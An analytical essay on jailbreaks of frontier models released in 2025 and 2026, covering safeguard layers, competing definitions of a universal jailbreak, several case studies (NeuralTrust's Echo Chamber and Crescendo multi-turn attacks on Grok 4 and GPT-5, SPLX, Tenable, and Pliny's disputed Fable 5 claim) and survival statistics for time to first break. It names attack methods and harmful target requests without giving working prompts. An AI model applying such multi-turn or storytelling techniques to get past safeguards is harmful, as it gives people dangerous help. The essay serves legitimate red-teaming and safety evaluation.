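# How fast outsiders jailbreak new AI models, and what that speed says about safety

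## What a jailbreak is and how its speed is counted

The AI company Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Less than 48 hours later, an anonymous researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have found a way past the model's protections. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reported the claim under a headline that described the model as hacked. Similar stories follow most releases of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. A company announces strong protections, someone outside the company reports getting past them, and readers treat the delay between the two events as a measure of how safe the model is. Whether the delay measures safety depends on what the protections were, who attacked them and what exactly was timed.

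### Safeguards

A capable language model can write software and explain science, and some of that ability would help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop such misuse. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, covers safeguards inside the model and in the system around it. Developers use several safeguards at once because they expect each to fail some of the time.

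In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline requests that could lead to serious harm. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that read the conversation as it happens. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses two kinds. An input classifier checks every request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier then reads the request and the answer together. Either one can block and log the exchange. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

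Monitoring works more slowly. Staff or automated systems search stored conversations for patterns of misuse, which is why Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable 5. Account bans come later still. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues suspends a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns and bans that user, and in the worst cases reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for the user to return under another name.

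A release-day screenshot of a forbidden answer is evidence that refusal training and the classifiers let one exchange through. It doesn't show whether monitoring or bans work, because those act later and might have caught the same account the next day.

Also, a blocked request is not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past such a classifier may receive only routine help fixing faulty code.

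### Jailbreaks and success rates

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Kumari's *Explained* cites a broader definition from Microsoft's threat intelligence group, in which a jailbreak is a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards were for. This definition covers both getting a model to swear and getting it to assist with a weapon.

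A one-off jailbreak has been shown to work on one or a few requests, with no evidence that it works on others. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity, but testers disagree about how much it must unlock. Clymer and colleagues strictly define it as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that draws the same answer an unrestricted model would give. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defines it more loosely as a method that bypasses the safeguards "very broadly" and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) defines it by use, as a jailbreak that lets someone carry through a harmful process requiring many exchanges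 with the model, rather than just getting it to say one toxic thing. A technique that worked on two thirds of a test set might well count as universal for Anthropic but would not meet Clymer and colleagues' standard. Developers have begun to use severity scales to grade jailbreaks that fall between one-off and universal.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Counting every non-refusal as a success for the attacker gives success rates of 8.5% and 41%. These are upper limits, because a model can answer without giving anything useful.

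A success rate can change a great deal depending on whether it is calculated per attempt or per request. In a hypothetical test, an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. But if the 50 successes fall on 50 different requests, the success rate per request is 50%. Both figures are correct, so a developer could quote the lower one and a critic the higher.

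### Who attacks, with what access

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. Four kinds of people red-team language models, and they differ in how much of the system they can see and what they tell the public.

The developer's own staff start testing earliest and have the most access. They can work on the model before it is finished, run a version without safeguards for comparison and check which classifiers each request triggered. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and also tested the model with automated attackers. Developers publish their results in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for static jailbreak tests and for tests that run over several turns of conversation. The company chooses the tests and decides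 how much detail to publish.

Government institutes and contracted firms also get access before release, by agreement with the developer. The two institutes that come up most often are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reports that the public launch of GPT-5.6 followed roughly two weeks of testing and limited preview, including an evaluation by CAISI. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, but it doesn't say how many hours each spent. It has since promised government partners early access to the safeguards as well as to the models. These testers tend to report to the developer first. Davies describes how testers routinely find attacks, report them and work with the company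 on repairs. The public hears about this work afterwards through system cards, papers and the occasional talk.

Bounties pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer go further and buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice criminal might conceivably spend. Jailbreaks reported to the company may never reach the press. For example, Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 collects potential cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a vulnerability-disclosure platform, for the company's own review.

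In public red-teaming, people outside the developer test a released model and report openly what they find. They are usually unpaid and uncoordinated. They have the same access as an ordinary customer, so they see the model's answers and block notices but have to guess at the rest. They mostly publish successes, often within minutes, and rarely report failed attempts. Infobae reports that the Discord community Pliny runs has more than 20,000 members. It also relays an account from *Time* that Pliny began posting techniques after several companies ignored private warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) lend that complaint some support in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, where they argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell developers about the jailbreaks they find. Some public reports may therefore appear quickly because there is nowhere else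 to send them. The four groups also overlap, since Pliny has worked with OpenAI on strengthening its safeguards.

Because the groups have such different access and publishing habits, they give conflicting impressions of how easy models are to break. Davies remarks that Twitter makes it look very easy, while some company papers make it look very hard. He attributes this partly to companies focusing on a narrow set of the most dangerous requests. A model can be robust on those and look good in its system card, yet still be jailbroken almost at once when somebody asks for something merely offensive.

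### Four meanings of speed

Reports of a "fast" break draw on four different quantities.

The measure used in headlines is calendar time, the time from a model's release to the first public report of a jailbreak. Anyone can calculate it from those two dates, but it depends heavily on how many people are trying and how soon they post.

Expert time is the number of working hours a skilled tester or team spends before finding a jailbreak. Davies uses it throughout his talk but calls it "a pretty rough metric". Clymer and colleagues base a method on it, but they keep measuring after the first success. They plot each red team member's hours against the number of harmful requests fulfilled, which distinguishes a tester who got one answer in the first hour and nothing more from one who got everything in the tenth.

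When software does the attacking, the number of attempts is the natural unit, because hours of human work mean little. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an independent comparison of developers' safeguards, is based on several hundred thousand prompts that an automated toolkit assembled and sent.

The cost in money includes wages, computing, accounts and the price of a jailbreak bought from someone else. This measure is useful because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, define the novice they worry about as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available.

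An invented example shows how much the four measures can differ. Suppose 500 people each spend two hours on a new model on its release day, and one of them posts a working jailbreak that evening. Two professional testers each work on a different model for eight hours a day, five days a week, and find a comparable jailbreak at the end of the fifth week. Everyone makes 20 attempts an hour, and everyone's time costs $50 an hour.

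| Measure | 500 people on release day | Two testers over five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 day | 35 days |
| Working time | 1,000 hours | 400 hours |
| Attempts | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of labour | $50,000 | $20,000 |

By the calendar, the professionals' model lasted 35 times as long. By every other measure it was the easier one to break.

The 1,000 hours are also not equivalent to 1,000 hours of work by a coordinated team of experts, because strangers working separately repeat one another's failures and most of them are not experts. The person who succeeded spent two hours at most. If the crowd is made up of volunteers, nobody pays the $50,000. Whoever reads the post the next morning may be able to use the jailbreak in minutes, at almost no cost, however long the search took.

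### What an early warning has to do

A fast jailbreak can serve as an early warning only if it comes before the harm, is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not, and leaves time to act. An alarm that sounds an hour before an attack is early but may still leave too little time to respond.

How much time is enough depends on how quickly a developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues assume it takes one month to bring risk back down after noticing that it is rising, a figure they call an arbitrary stand-in, so they ask that safeguard tests bound the risk a month ahead. One real case was somewhat quicker. The US government acted on a reported bypass of Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. Anthropic took the model offline and by June 30 had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

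The requirement that the signal track real danger has a simple mathematical form. Write D for a dangerous model and S for the signal, here a public break within a few days of release. Then

odds of D after seeing S = odds of D before × P(S given D) / P(S given not D).

S affects the probability of danger only through the last ratio. As an illustration, suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 90% of the others are broken in the first days. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a fast break raises the probability of danger from 10% to 10.5%. If the shares were 60% and 10%, the ratio would be 6 and the probability would rise to 40%. Davies said in late 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test, and Anthropic holds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that are not universal. If they are right, the fact that somebody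 broke a model is almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous. Any useful evidence would have to come from how long the break took, what it unlocked or who managed it.

The coverage makes two claims about that timing, often implicitly. The first is that a fast break shows a model is dangerous. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) comes close to this claim, judging the model "not the most secure" based on two security vendors' reports a day after its unveiling. The claim holds only if quick breaks are more common among models that give real uplift, meaning that a person can cause more harm with the model than without it.

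The other claim is that a slower break shows a safer model. Supporting it requires two times in the same unit, from attackers of similar skill and number who were trying to get the same kind of request answered. Davies makes the claim carefully, with caveats, when he interprets the growing number of hours his team needs to break a model as real progress in certain safeguards. Headlines that make the claim usually give only the two dates.

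## Jailbreak claims in the first days after a release

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and two days later a security firm called NeuralTrust reported a jailbreak. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and NeuralTrust reported a jailbreak the next day. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* compared the two: "After Grok-4 fell to a jailbreak in two days ..." Whether the shorter time means that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker depends on what NeuralTrust did each time.

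### The claims on record

Researchers at NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells security software for AI agents, published their own accounts of both attacks. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) describes the first, and *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes the second. Two other security vendors attacked GPT-5 in the same week. SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) the day after the release. On August 11, Tenable (2025) reported a jailbreak that it said took place within 24 hours of the release.

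The other person who regularly makes such claims is Pliny the Liberator. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reported that Pliny had "cracked" OpenAI's GPT-OSS models within hours. Those models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without any safeguards OpenAI places around its hosted models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes Anthropic's detailed rebuttal of Pliny's claim about Claude Fable 5.

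| Model | Release | Claimed time | Claimant | Output | Universal? | Did anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 2 days | NeuralTrust | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail, methamphetamine and a toxin | Not shown; three requests tested | No public check |
| GPT-OSS | Early August 2025 | "Within hours" | Pliny | Screenshots of specific instructions | Not shown | No public check |
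| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 1 day | NeuralTrust | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | Not shown; one request tested | No public check, but Tenable got similar output |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 1 day | SPLX | Scores on more than 1,000 attacks, and a reply to a request about bomb-making | Not shown | OpenAI answered by citing a different test |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Under 24 hours | Tenable | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | Not shown; one request tested | No public check, but NeuralTrust got similar output |
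| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Under 48 hours | Pliny | Screenshots on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | Not shown | Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim |

None of these claimants demonstrated a universal jailbreak in any sense that testers use. Their claims could still be true, since some of the attacks may have worked far more widely than their finders had time to show in a day or two. A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that the only party known to have examined a claim in detail was the company whose model was under attack.

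### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with a new method for handling dangerous requests, which it calls safe completion. The model tries to give as useful an answer as it can within safety limits instead of refusing outright. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* cites an OpenAI spokesperson who put the red-teaming before release at about 5,000 hours. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) cites the system card, which lists more than 9,000 hours by over 400 external testers and experts. Neither outlet explains the difference, and the lower figure may cover only part of the work. Microsoft also tested the model and said its red team had found one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model.

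In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 did about as well as two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, on StrongReject, an academic benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, according to SC Media. Anyone who read those results in the system card had some reason to expect GPT-5 to be about as easy to jailbreak as those models.

NeuralTrust's test was small. Jordà describes trying a single request by hand on gpt-5-chat, one version of the model, "to validate feasibility". The request was for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, and the only row in the results table reads "Successful instance observed". The jailbreak took three messages by SC Media's count. Jordà calls the results qualitative and doesn't say how many attempts were made, so the post shows that the method worked once but not how often it works.

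Tenable used a different published method and got the same kind of instructions in four questions. Two teams at separate companies had reached the same result within about a day, so NeuralTrust's success was unlikely to have been luck. GPT-5's protection against this particular request was weak, at least when the attacker spread the request over several messages.

SPLX ran a much larger test of a different kind, putting more than 1,000 attack scenarios to GPT-5 in three configurations and running the same suite on GPT-4o. The configurations differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. The first had no system prompt, the second had a basic safety instruction, and the third had a "hardened" prompt produced by SPLX's own software. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

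| System prompt | GPT-5 overall | GPT-4o overall | GPT-5 security | GPT-4o security | GPT-5 safety | GPT-4o safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 29 | 2.26 | 81.95 | 13.57 | 20.06 |
| Basic | 57 | 81 | 43.27 | 52.37 | 57.15 | 94.54 |
| SPLX's hardened prompt | 55 | 97 | 55.40 | 94.40 | 51.57 | 97.62 |

GPT-4o did better in every cell. This is a much sounder comparison between models than anything based on release dates, because one team ran the same set of attacks on both. The scores still need careful interpretation, because "security" combines jailbreaks with attempts to extract private data, while "safety" covers harmful content. GPT-4o's security score also dropped from 82 to 52 when SPLX added a basic safety instruction. It is hard to see why that would make a model so much less secure, and such a large drop suggests that the scores depend heavily on details of the test.

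Security Boulevard reported that GPT-5 without a system prompt failed 89% of the time, "allowing for a successful attack". That figure is 100 minus SPLX's overall score of 11, and the article's other failure rates (43% and 45% for GPT-5, 71% for GPT-4o) match the other overall scores in the same way. The overall score also covers what SPLX calls business alignment, which includes whether the model promotes a competitor's products or takes on tasks outside its assigned job, so 89% is not an attack success rate in the usual sense.

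An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the company takes steps to reduce malicious use and is continually improving its safeguards against jailbreaks. A spokesperson made the same point to CyberScoop when asked about the SPLX results, and added that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on StrongReject. OpenAI did not dispute in either reply that the model gave the Molotov instructions. Tenable wrote that OpenAI had said it was implementing fixes.

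Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that the developers' claims differed from his firm's scores because the two companies had probably run a narrow set of tests that were "not industry relevant". He was guessing, but the system card partly supports him. OpenAI wrote there that its red-teaming campaigns prioritized violent attack planning, jailbreaks that reliably evade the safeguards, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and biological weapons. A single successful conversation about a petrol bomb is still a fault in the safeguards, but it doesn't show that 9,000 hours of work on those priorities failed.

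Within days, the claims had moved into reference material. The OECD's AI incident monitor logs NeuralTrust's report in an entry titled *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), with an AI-generated summary. The reasoning given for the entry is that use of GPT-5 led directly to harmful content, and it counts the Molotov instructions themselves as that content. A United Nations University page cites SPLX's hardened scores of 97 and 55 as a sign that better reasoning can widen the gap between capability and control. Two models are far too few to support that general claim, and the scores can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of safety training, which also differed between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

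### Two days against 24 hours

The one strength of the comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is that the same firm attacked both models. Most comparisons of release-day jailbreaks mix attackers of unknown number and skill. These attacks were a month apart, so the team's general ability was probably similar for both.

NeuralTrust, however, had changed its method between the Grok 4 and GPT-5 attacks. According to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*, a description of the firm's basic attack, Echo Chamber, appeared on June 23, 2025, 16 days before Grok 4 came out. Auburn University's *Security of AI*, a mailing-list notice from that period, relays NeuralTrust's results on five models from OpenAI and Google, with success rates above 90% in half of the harm categories and above 40% in the rest. For Grok 4, the firm combined Echo Chamber with Crescendo, a method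 Microsoft researchers published in April 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* reports that the GPT-5 attack built on the Grok 4 one but replaced Crescendo, and Jordà also describes it as an adaptation of the Grok 4 approach.

Suppose a team needs 20 hours to build an attack and another four to adapt it to each model. It would break the first model in 24 hours and the second in four, even if both were equally hard to break. Reversing the release order would swap the times. The effect on NeuralTrust's times was smaller, because the firm had most of its attack ready before either release. But it had done more of the work in advance for GPT-5, and the gap to explain is only a day.

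Pignati says the team tested Grok 4 by hand between July 9 and July 11 and confirmed the jailbreak on July 11, so the first success could have come earlier. For GPT-5, the main public date is when the blog post was published. Neither post gives the number of people involved or the hours they worked, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much expert time either jailbreak took.

The reuse of an old attack also reflects badly on the developers, which the speed comparison misses. OpenAI had 45 days between the public description of Echo Chamber and the release of GPT-5, and NeuralTrust had already reported success against GPT-4o. xAI had 16 days. When an attack that a developer could have read about six weeks earlier still works on launch day after some adaptation, that suggests slow repair. CyberScoop similarly complained that many of the weaknesses outside researchers found in GPT-5 were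 ones developers had already discovered and patched in older models. SPLX noted that one of its most effective attacks on GPT-5 exploited weaknesses similar to ones it had exposed in Grok 4 and two Chinese models. A reused attack tests whether a known problem is still there, but it provides little evidence about how long a determined person would need to find a new one.

NeuralTrust also tested the two models differently. On Grok 4, it tried three requests without a system prompt and published a success rate for each: 67% for the Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. Pignati doesn't give the number of attempts, so 67% could mean two successes out of three. The rates still imply that a fair share of attempts failed, and Pignati mentions that Grok 4 flagged some of the early conversations. OODA Loop's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* repeated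 the three rates and called the result a "swift collapse". For GPT-5, NeuralTrust reported one success on one request and didn't mention any failures, so readers can't tell whether it also tried the other two requests without success.

Both tests asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, which is a weak test because the weapon is crude and people have known how to make one for generations. SecurityWeek calls the request "a common test to prove a jailbreak", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* traces it to the paper that introduced Crescendo. Reusing a standard request makes results easier to compare with earlier ones. But it also means that the reported time to a jailbreak is the time to the first failure in an area where developers have not put their strongest safeguards, which they reserve for domains such as biological weapons. Of NeuralTrust's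 three requests, the one about a toxin comes closest to those domains. It had the lowest success rate on Grok 4, and there is no published figure for GPT-5.

NeuralTrust could have tested the comparison fairly with little effort by running its August attack on Grok 4 and its July attack on GPT-5, using the same three requests and the same number of attempts each time. Without that test, the drop from two days to 24 hours mostly reflects which model came out second.

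### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

Pliny's June 2026 claim was broader than the vendors'. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny posted screenshots covering several sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had declined in conversation, which it described as a well-known limitation of nearly all large language models. It added that wearing down the refusals does not switch off the classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from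 public sources. It said that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Refusal training is itself a safeguard, so getting a model to help after it has refused is a jailbreak under the usual definition, even if the classifiers are not bypassed. Anthropic reserved the word for a much more serious event. The same screenshots can therefore show a jailbreak in the usual sense but not in Anthropic's, and readers can't tell from the headline which sense is meant.

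Anthropic's claim that some of the answers came from another model is plausible, because blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, though SecurityWeek doesn't report which model Anthropic thought responsible. If so, some of the screenshots show the safeguard working. But only Anthropic can see its logs, and it had an interest in finding that the safeguard had worked. The company later said that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it were either "entirely benign responses" or minor findings that gave no uplift specific to its most capable models. It was responding to the US government's order to suspend the model, which it believed was based on a different, narrow bypass. No independent tester appears to have published a check of Pliny's examples, so the jailbreak claim remains disputed.

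### Releases without a clear first day

By early October 2026, no comparably prominent claim seems to have followed the release of GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It is unclear whether one followed the release of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The apparent lack of such claims may be a sign of progress. In its own testing, OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges.

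OpenAI's staged release could also explain much of the quiet. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in an access programme would get Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers following "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Organisations with privileged access have a reason not to post screenshots. The people who would post them get the model later and can't test the capabilities that worry OpenAI most.

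A staged release also makes it unclear when to start counting. Suppose a company announces a model and gives it to partners on a Monday, ordinary customers get it on Thursday, and one of them posts a jailbreak on Friday. The jailbreak took four days if counted from the announcement, but only one if counted from public access. The press treated the releases of Grok 4 and GPT-5 as single-day events, and comparing their times with any time for Astra would first require deciding which date to count from.

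The end of the interval can be just as unclear. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI security, says that in July 2026 it found jailbreaks of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. It emailed Moonshot on July 27 and wrote again about a week later, but news outlets did not report the findings until around the start of October. Aliyeva's *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* reports that the outputs included instructions related to biological weapons and contract killings, and that Moonshot has begun an internal review. Using the first public report as the end of the interval dates these jailbreaks more than two months too late. On this measure, a model looks harder to jailbreak when researchers tell the developer first and wait for an answer than when they publish at once.

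### What the claimants gain

All four companies behind these claims sell products that the claims help promote. Tenable ends its post by calling products like its own AI Exposure "vitally important". Pignati concludes that filters that check one message at a time are not enough and recommends NeuralTrust's gateway, which tracks whole conversations. SPLX ends by offering a free scan, and one of the three configurations it tested was its own product. SPLX writes in its summary that the hardened prompt "brings GPT-5 to enterprise-grade safety levels". But in its own table, GPT-5 scored 55 overall with that prompt, slightly below the 57 it got with the basic one. The safety score also fell, though security and business alignment improved. The summary therefore gives a better impression of the product than the data support.

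Pliny has no comparable product in these reports, but does have a large following and a reputation for breaking models quickly. With that audience, a screenshot on the first evening gets more attention than a more serious jailbreak found three weeks later.

These motives affect what vendors test and publish, which shortens the reported time to a jailbreak even if nobody invents a result. Nothing suggests that the vendors did. A team in a hurry will try an attack it already has on the newest model, with a request that is likely to work. It has little reason to continue after the first success, and even less to write a post about a model it couldn't break.

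Developers have interests too, and on launch day theirs are often the only statements available besides those of outside testers. Microsoft, for example, praised GPT-5 on the day of its release. Outside testers who publish within a day give customers a second opinion while they are still deciding whether to use the model. These testers don't need the developer's permission, and they attack something close to what customers get, although a test without a system prompt is less close. Anyone with an account can also check their results the same day by sending the same request to the same model. Tenable's result provided something like a check on NeuralTrust's, though only by coincidence.

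Vendors could make such posts more informative with little extra work by stating how many people worked on the attack and for how long, how many conversations failed, and how the same attack did on older models that day. Among these reports, SPLX's includes a comparison with an older model, and Pignati's gives success rates for several requests. Jordà's post on GPT-5, the source of the "24 hours" in SecurityWeek's comparison, includes neither.

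## The statistics of a first break

The time to first jailbreak is the fastest result among everyone who tried. Basic probability shows that it depends strongly on how many people tried, and that we can learn little from a single time even if we know that number.

### More attackers, faster breaks

Suppose that N people attack a model independently and that each has a constant hazard r. The hazard is the chance of a break in the next unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it is constant, an attacker who has failed for a week is no closer to success than one who has just started. The chance that one attacker still has no jailbreak after time t is e^(−rt), and the chance that none of the N has one is

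P(no break by time t) = (e^(−rt))^N = e^(−Nrt).

This is the same curve that a single attacker with hazard Nr would produce, so the expected time to the first break is 1/(Nr).

If each attacker has about one chance in 1,000 of breaking a model in a given hour, a hundred attackers will take ten hours on average to produce the first break. Suppose a second model is twice as hard to break, so that each attacker has one chance in 2,000 per hour, but it draws a thousand attackers. Its first break will take two hours on average, a fifth of the time the easier model lasted.

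The calendar time therefore gives information only about the product of N and r. Calculating r, which describes the model, requires knowing N, but nobody counts the people who try to jailbreak a new model on its release day. N is probably highest for the most famous models, which would cause them to be jailbroken sooner than obscure models with equally good safeguards.

The formula also leaves out delays that a larger crowd can't shorten, such as the time it takes to check a result and write a post about it. If that takes 12 hours, the reports in the example appear after 22 and 14 hours instead of 10 and 2. With a large enough crowd, this delay makes up almost all of the reported time, so the reported times for different models are nearly the same.

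Attackers differ in skill, but this changes the derivation only slightly. Their hazards add, so the expected time to the first break is 1 divided by the sum of their hazards. Suppose 490 novices each have hazard r and ten experts each have hazard 100r. The experts contribute 1,000r of the total of 1,490r, or about two thirds. Doubling the number of novices would shorten the expected time by 25%, while adding ten more experts would shorten it by 40%. The number of attackers, even when known, is therefore a poor guide to the expected time, because so much depends on whether a few experts are interested.

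Attackers who share findings are a bigger problem for the formula, because they are no longer independent. If they repeat one another's failures, a thousand people may be no more effective than a few dozen working independently. But if they build on one another's partial successes, the hazard rises over time, and the group may succeed sooner than the same people would separately. An online community of jailbreakers probably does some of both. In either case, a bigger crowd should still produce an earlier first break, but ten times as many people will not cut the time to exactly a tenth.

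### Attacks that exist before the model

The hazard is also unlikely to be constant on the first day, because attackers begin with what worked on earlier models. Suppose there are 50 known attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of still working on a new release. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Anyone who tries everything on the list has a 92% chance of a jailbreak without discovering anything new. How long this takes depends mainly on how fast they can get through the list.

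Now suppose the developer halves each attack's chance of working to 2.5%. The expected number of working attacks falls from 2.5 to 1.25, but the chance of an immediate break falls only to 72%. If the list has meanwhile grown to 100 attacks, that chance is back at 92%. To have an even chance of surviving the original 50, the developer would have to cut each attack's chance of working to about 1.4%. A developer could therefore make steady progress for years while headlines continued to report immediate breaks.

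The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Known attacks come in families that exploit similar weaknesses, and a repair that stops one member may stop the others, so the variety of known attacks can matter more than their number. If the 50 attacks belong to five families of ten, and each family works or fails as a whole, the chance of an immediate break is only 23%, although the expected number of working attacks is still 2.5.

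### How little one time reveals

If the first break comes 24 hours after release and the hazard is constant, the 95% confidence interval for the average time to a first break runs from about 6.5 hours to 950 hours, or almost 40 days. If the average were 6.5 hours, there would be a 2.5% chance of the first break taking 24 hours or longer, and if it were 950 hours, there would be a 2.5% chance of it coming within 24 hours. The online calculator *Estimating the confidence interval for an exponential failure rate* uses the general version of this method, which is based on the chi-squared distribution and works for any number of events.

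That interval covers only the average time for this crowd. Multiplying it by the size of the crowd gives the time one typical attacker would need alone. If the crowd could have been anywhere from 50 to 500 people, that time is between two weeks and 54 years.

Comparing two models is no easier. When two constant hazards race each other, each has a chance of finishing first equal to its share of the total hazard. It follows that if two models are equally robust and face equal crowds, the chance that one of them lasts at least k times as long as the other is

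2/(k + 1).

The times to first break of two equally robust models will differ by a factor of two or more in two cases out of three, so the gap between NeuralTrust's two days for Grok 4 and one day for GPT-5 is about what chance alone would produce. A tenfold or greater difference would still occur 18% of the time. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the ratio has to reach 39, as it would if one model were broken in 24 hours and the other lasted 39 days.

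Real differences are just as easy to miss. If one model is twice as hard to break as another and both face the same crowd, the harder one will still be broken first a third of the time. A tester would need roughly 33 independent first breaks of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference at the 5% significance level.

These figures depend on the hazard being constant. If attackers learn as they go, the hazard rises and the times bunch together, so each one is more informative. An unknown mix of experts and novices, or a batch of old attacks that may or may not work, spreads the times out and makes each one less informative. In either case, a comparison based on one time per model would still be unreliable.

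### Survival curves

A public release produces only one first break, but a researcher can repeat a test on many requests or with many teams. Survival analysis, a standard set of methods in medicine and engineering, is used for data on how long something lasts before an event such as a relapse or a breakdown. It also handles censored results, which come from tests that end before the event happens. For example, a tester who gives up after 40 hours knows only that a break takes more than 40 hours.

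The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of cases still unbroken after time t. The Kaplan-Meier estimator builds this curve from incomplete data. At each time when breaks occur, it multiplies the current value of the curve by

1 − d/n,

where d is the number of breaks at that time and n is the number of cases that were still unbroken and under test just before.

Suppose ten teams attack a model. Two succeed at hour 5. Three leave for other work at hour 10 without succeeding. One succeeds at hour 20, and the remaining four stop at hour 40, also without success. After hour 5 the curve is at 8/10, or 0.80. At hour 20 only five teams are still working and one of them succeeds, so the curve falls to 0.80 × 4/5 = 0.64. Treating the three early leavers as if they had worked the full 40 hours would give 0.70, and discarding them would give 0.57. The estimator counts only the ten hours they worked,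 and it assumes that teams don't leave because of how the attack is going. If the weakest teams leave first, the remaining ones are better than average and the curve will fall too far.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied survival models to long conversations with language models, with a wrong answer as the event. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied the Kaplan-Meier estimator to jailbreaks. Topol tested three small models, run on a laptop, with 60 harmful requests, 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol sent each request to a model up to ten times in the same words, stopping at the first answer that another model judged to be a jailbreak.

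| Model | Unbroken after 5 tries | Unbroken after 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 0.97 | 0.93 |

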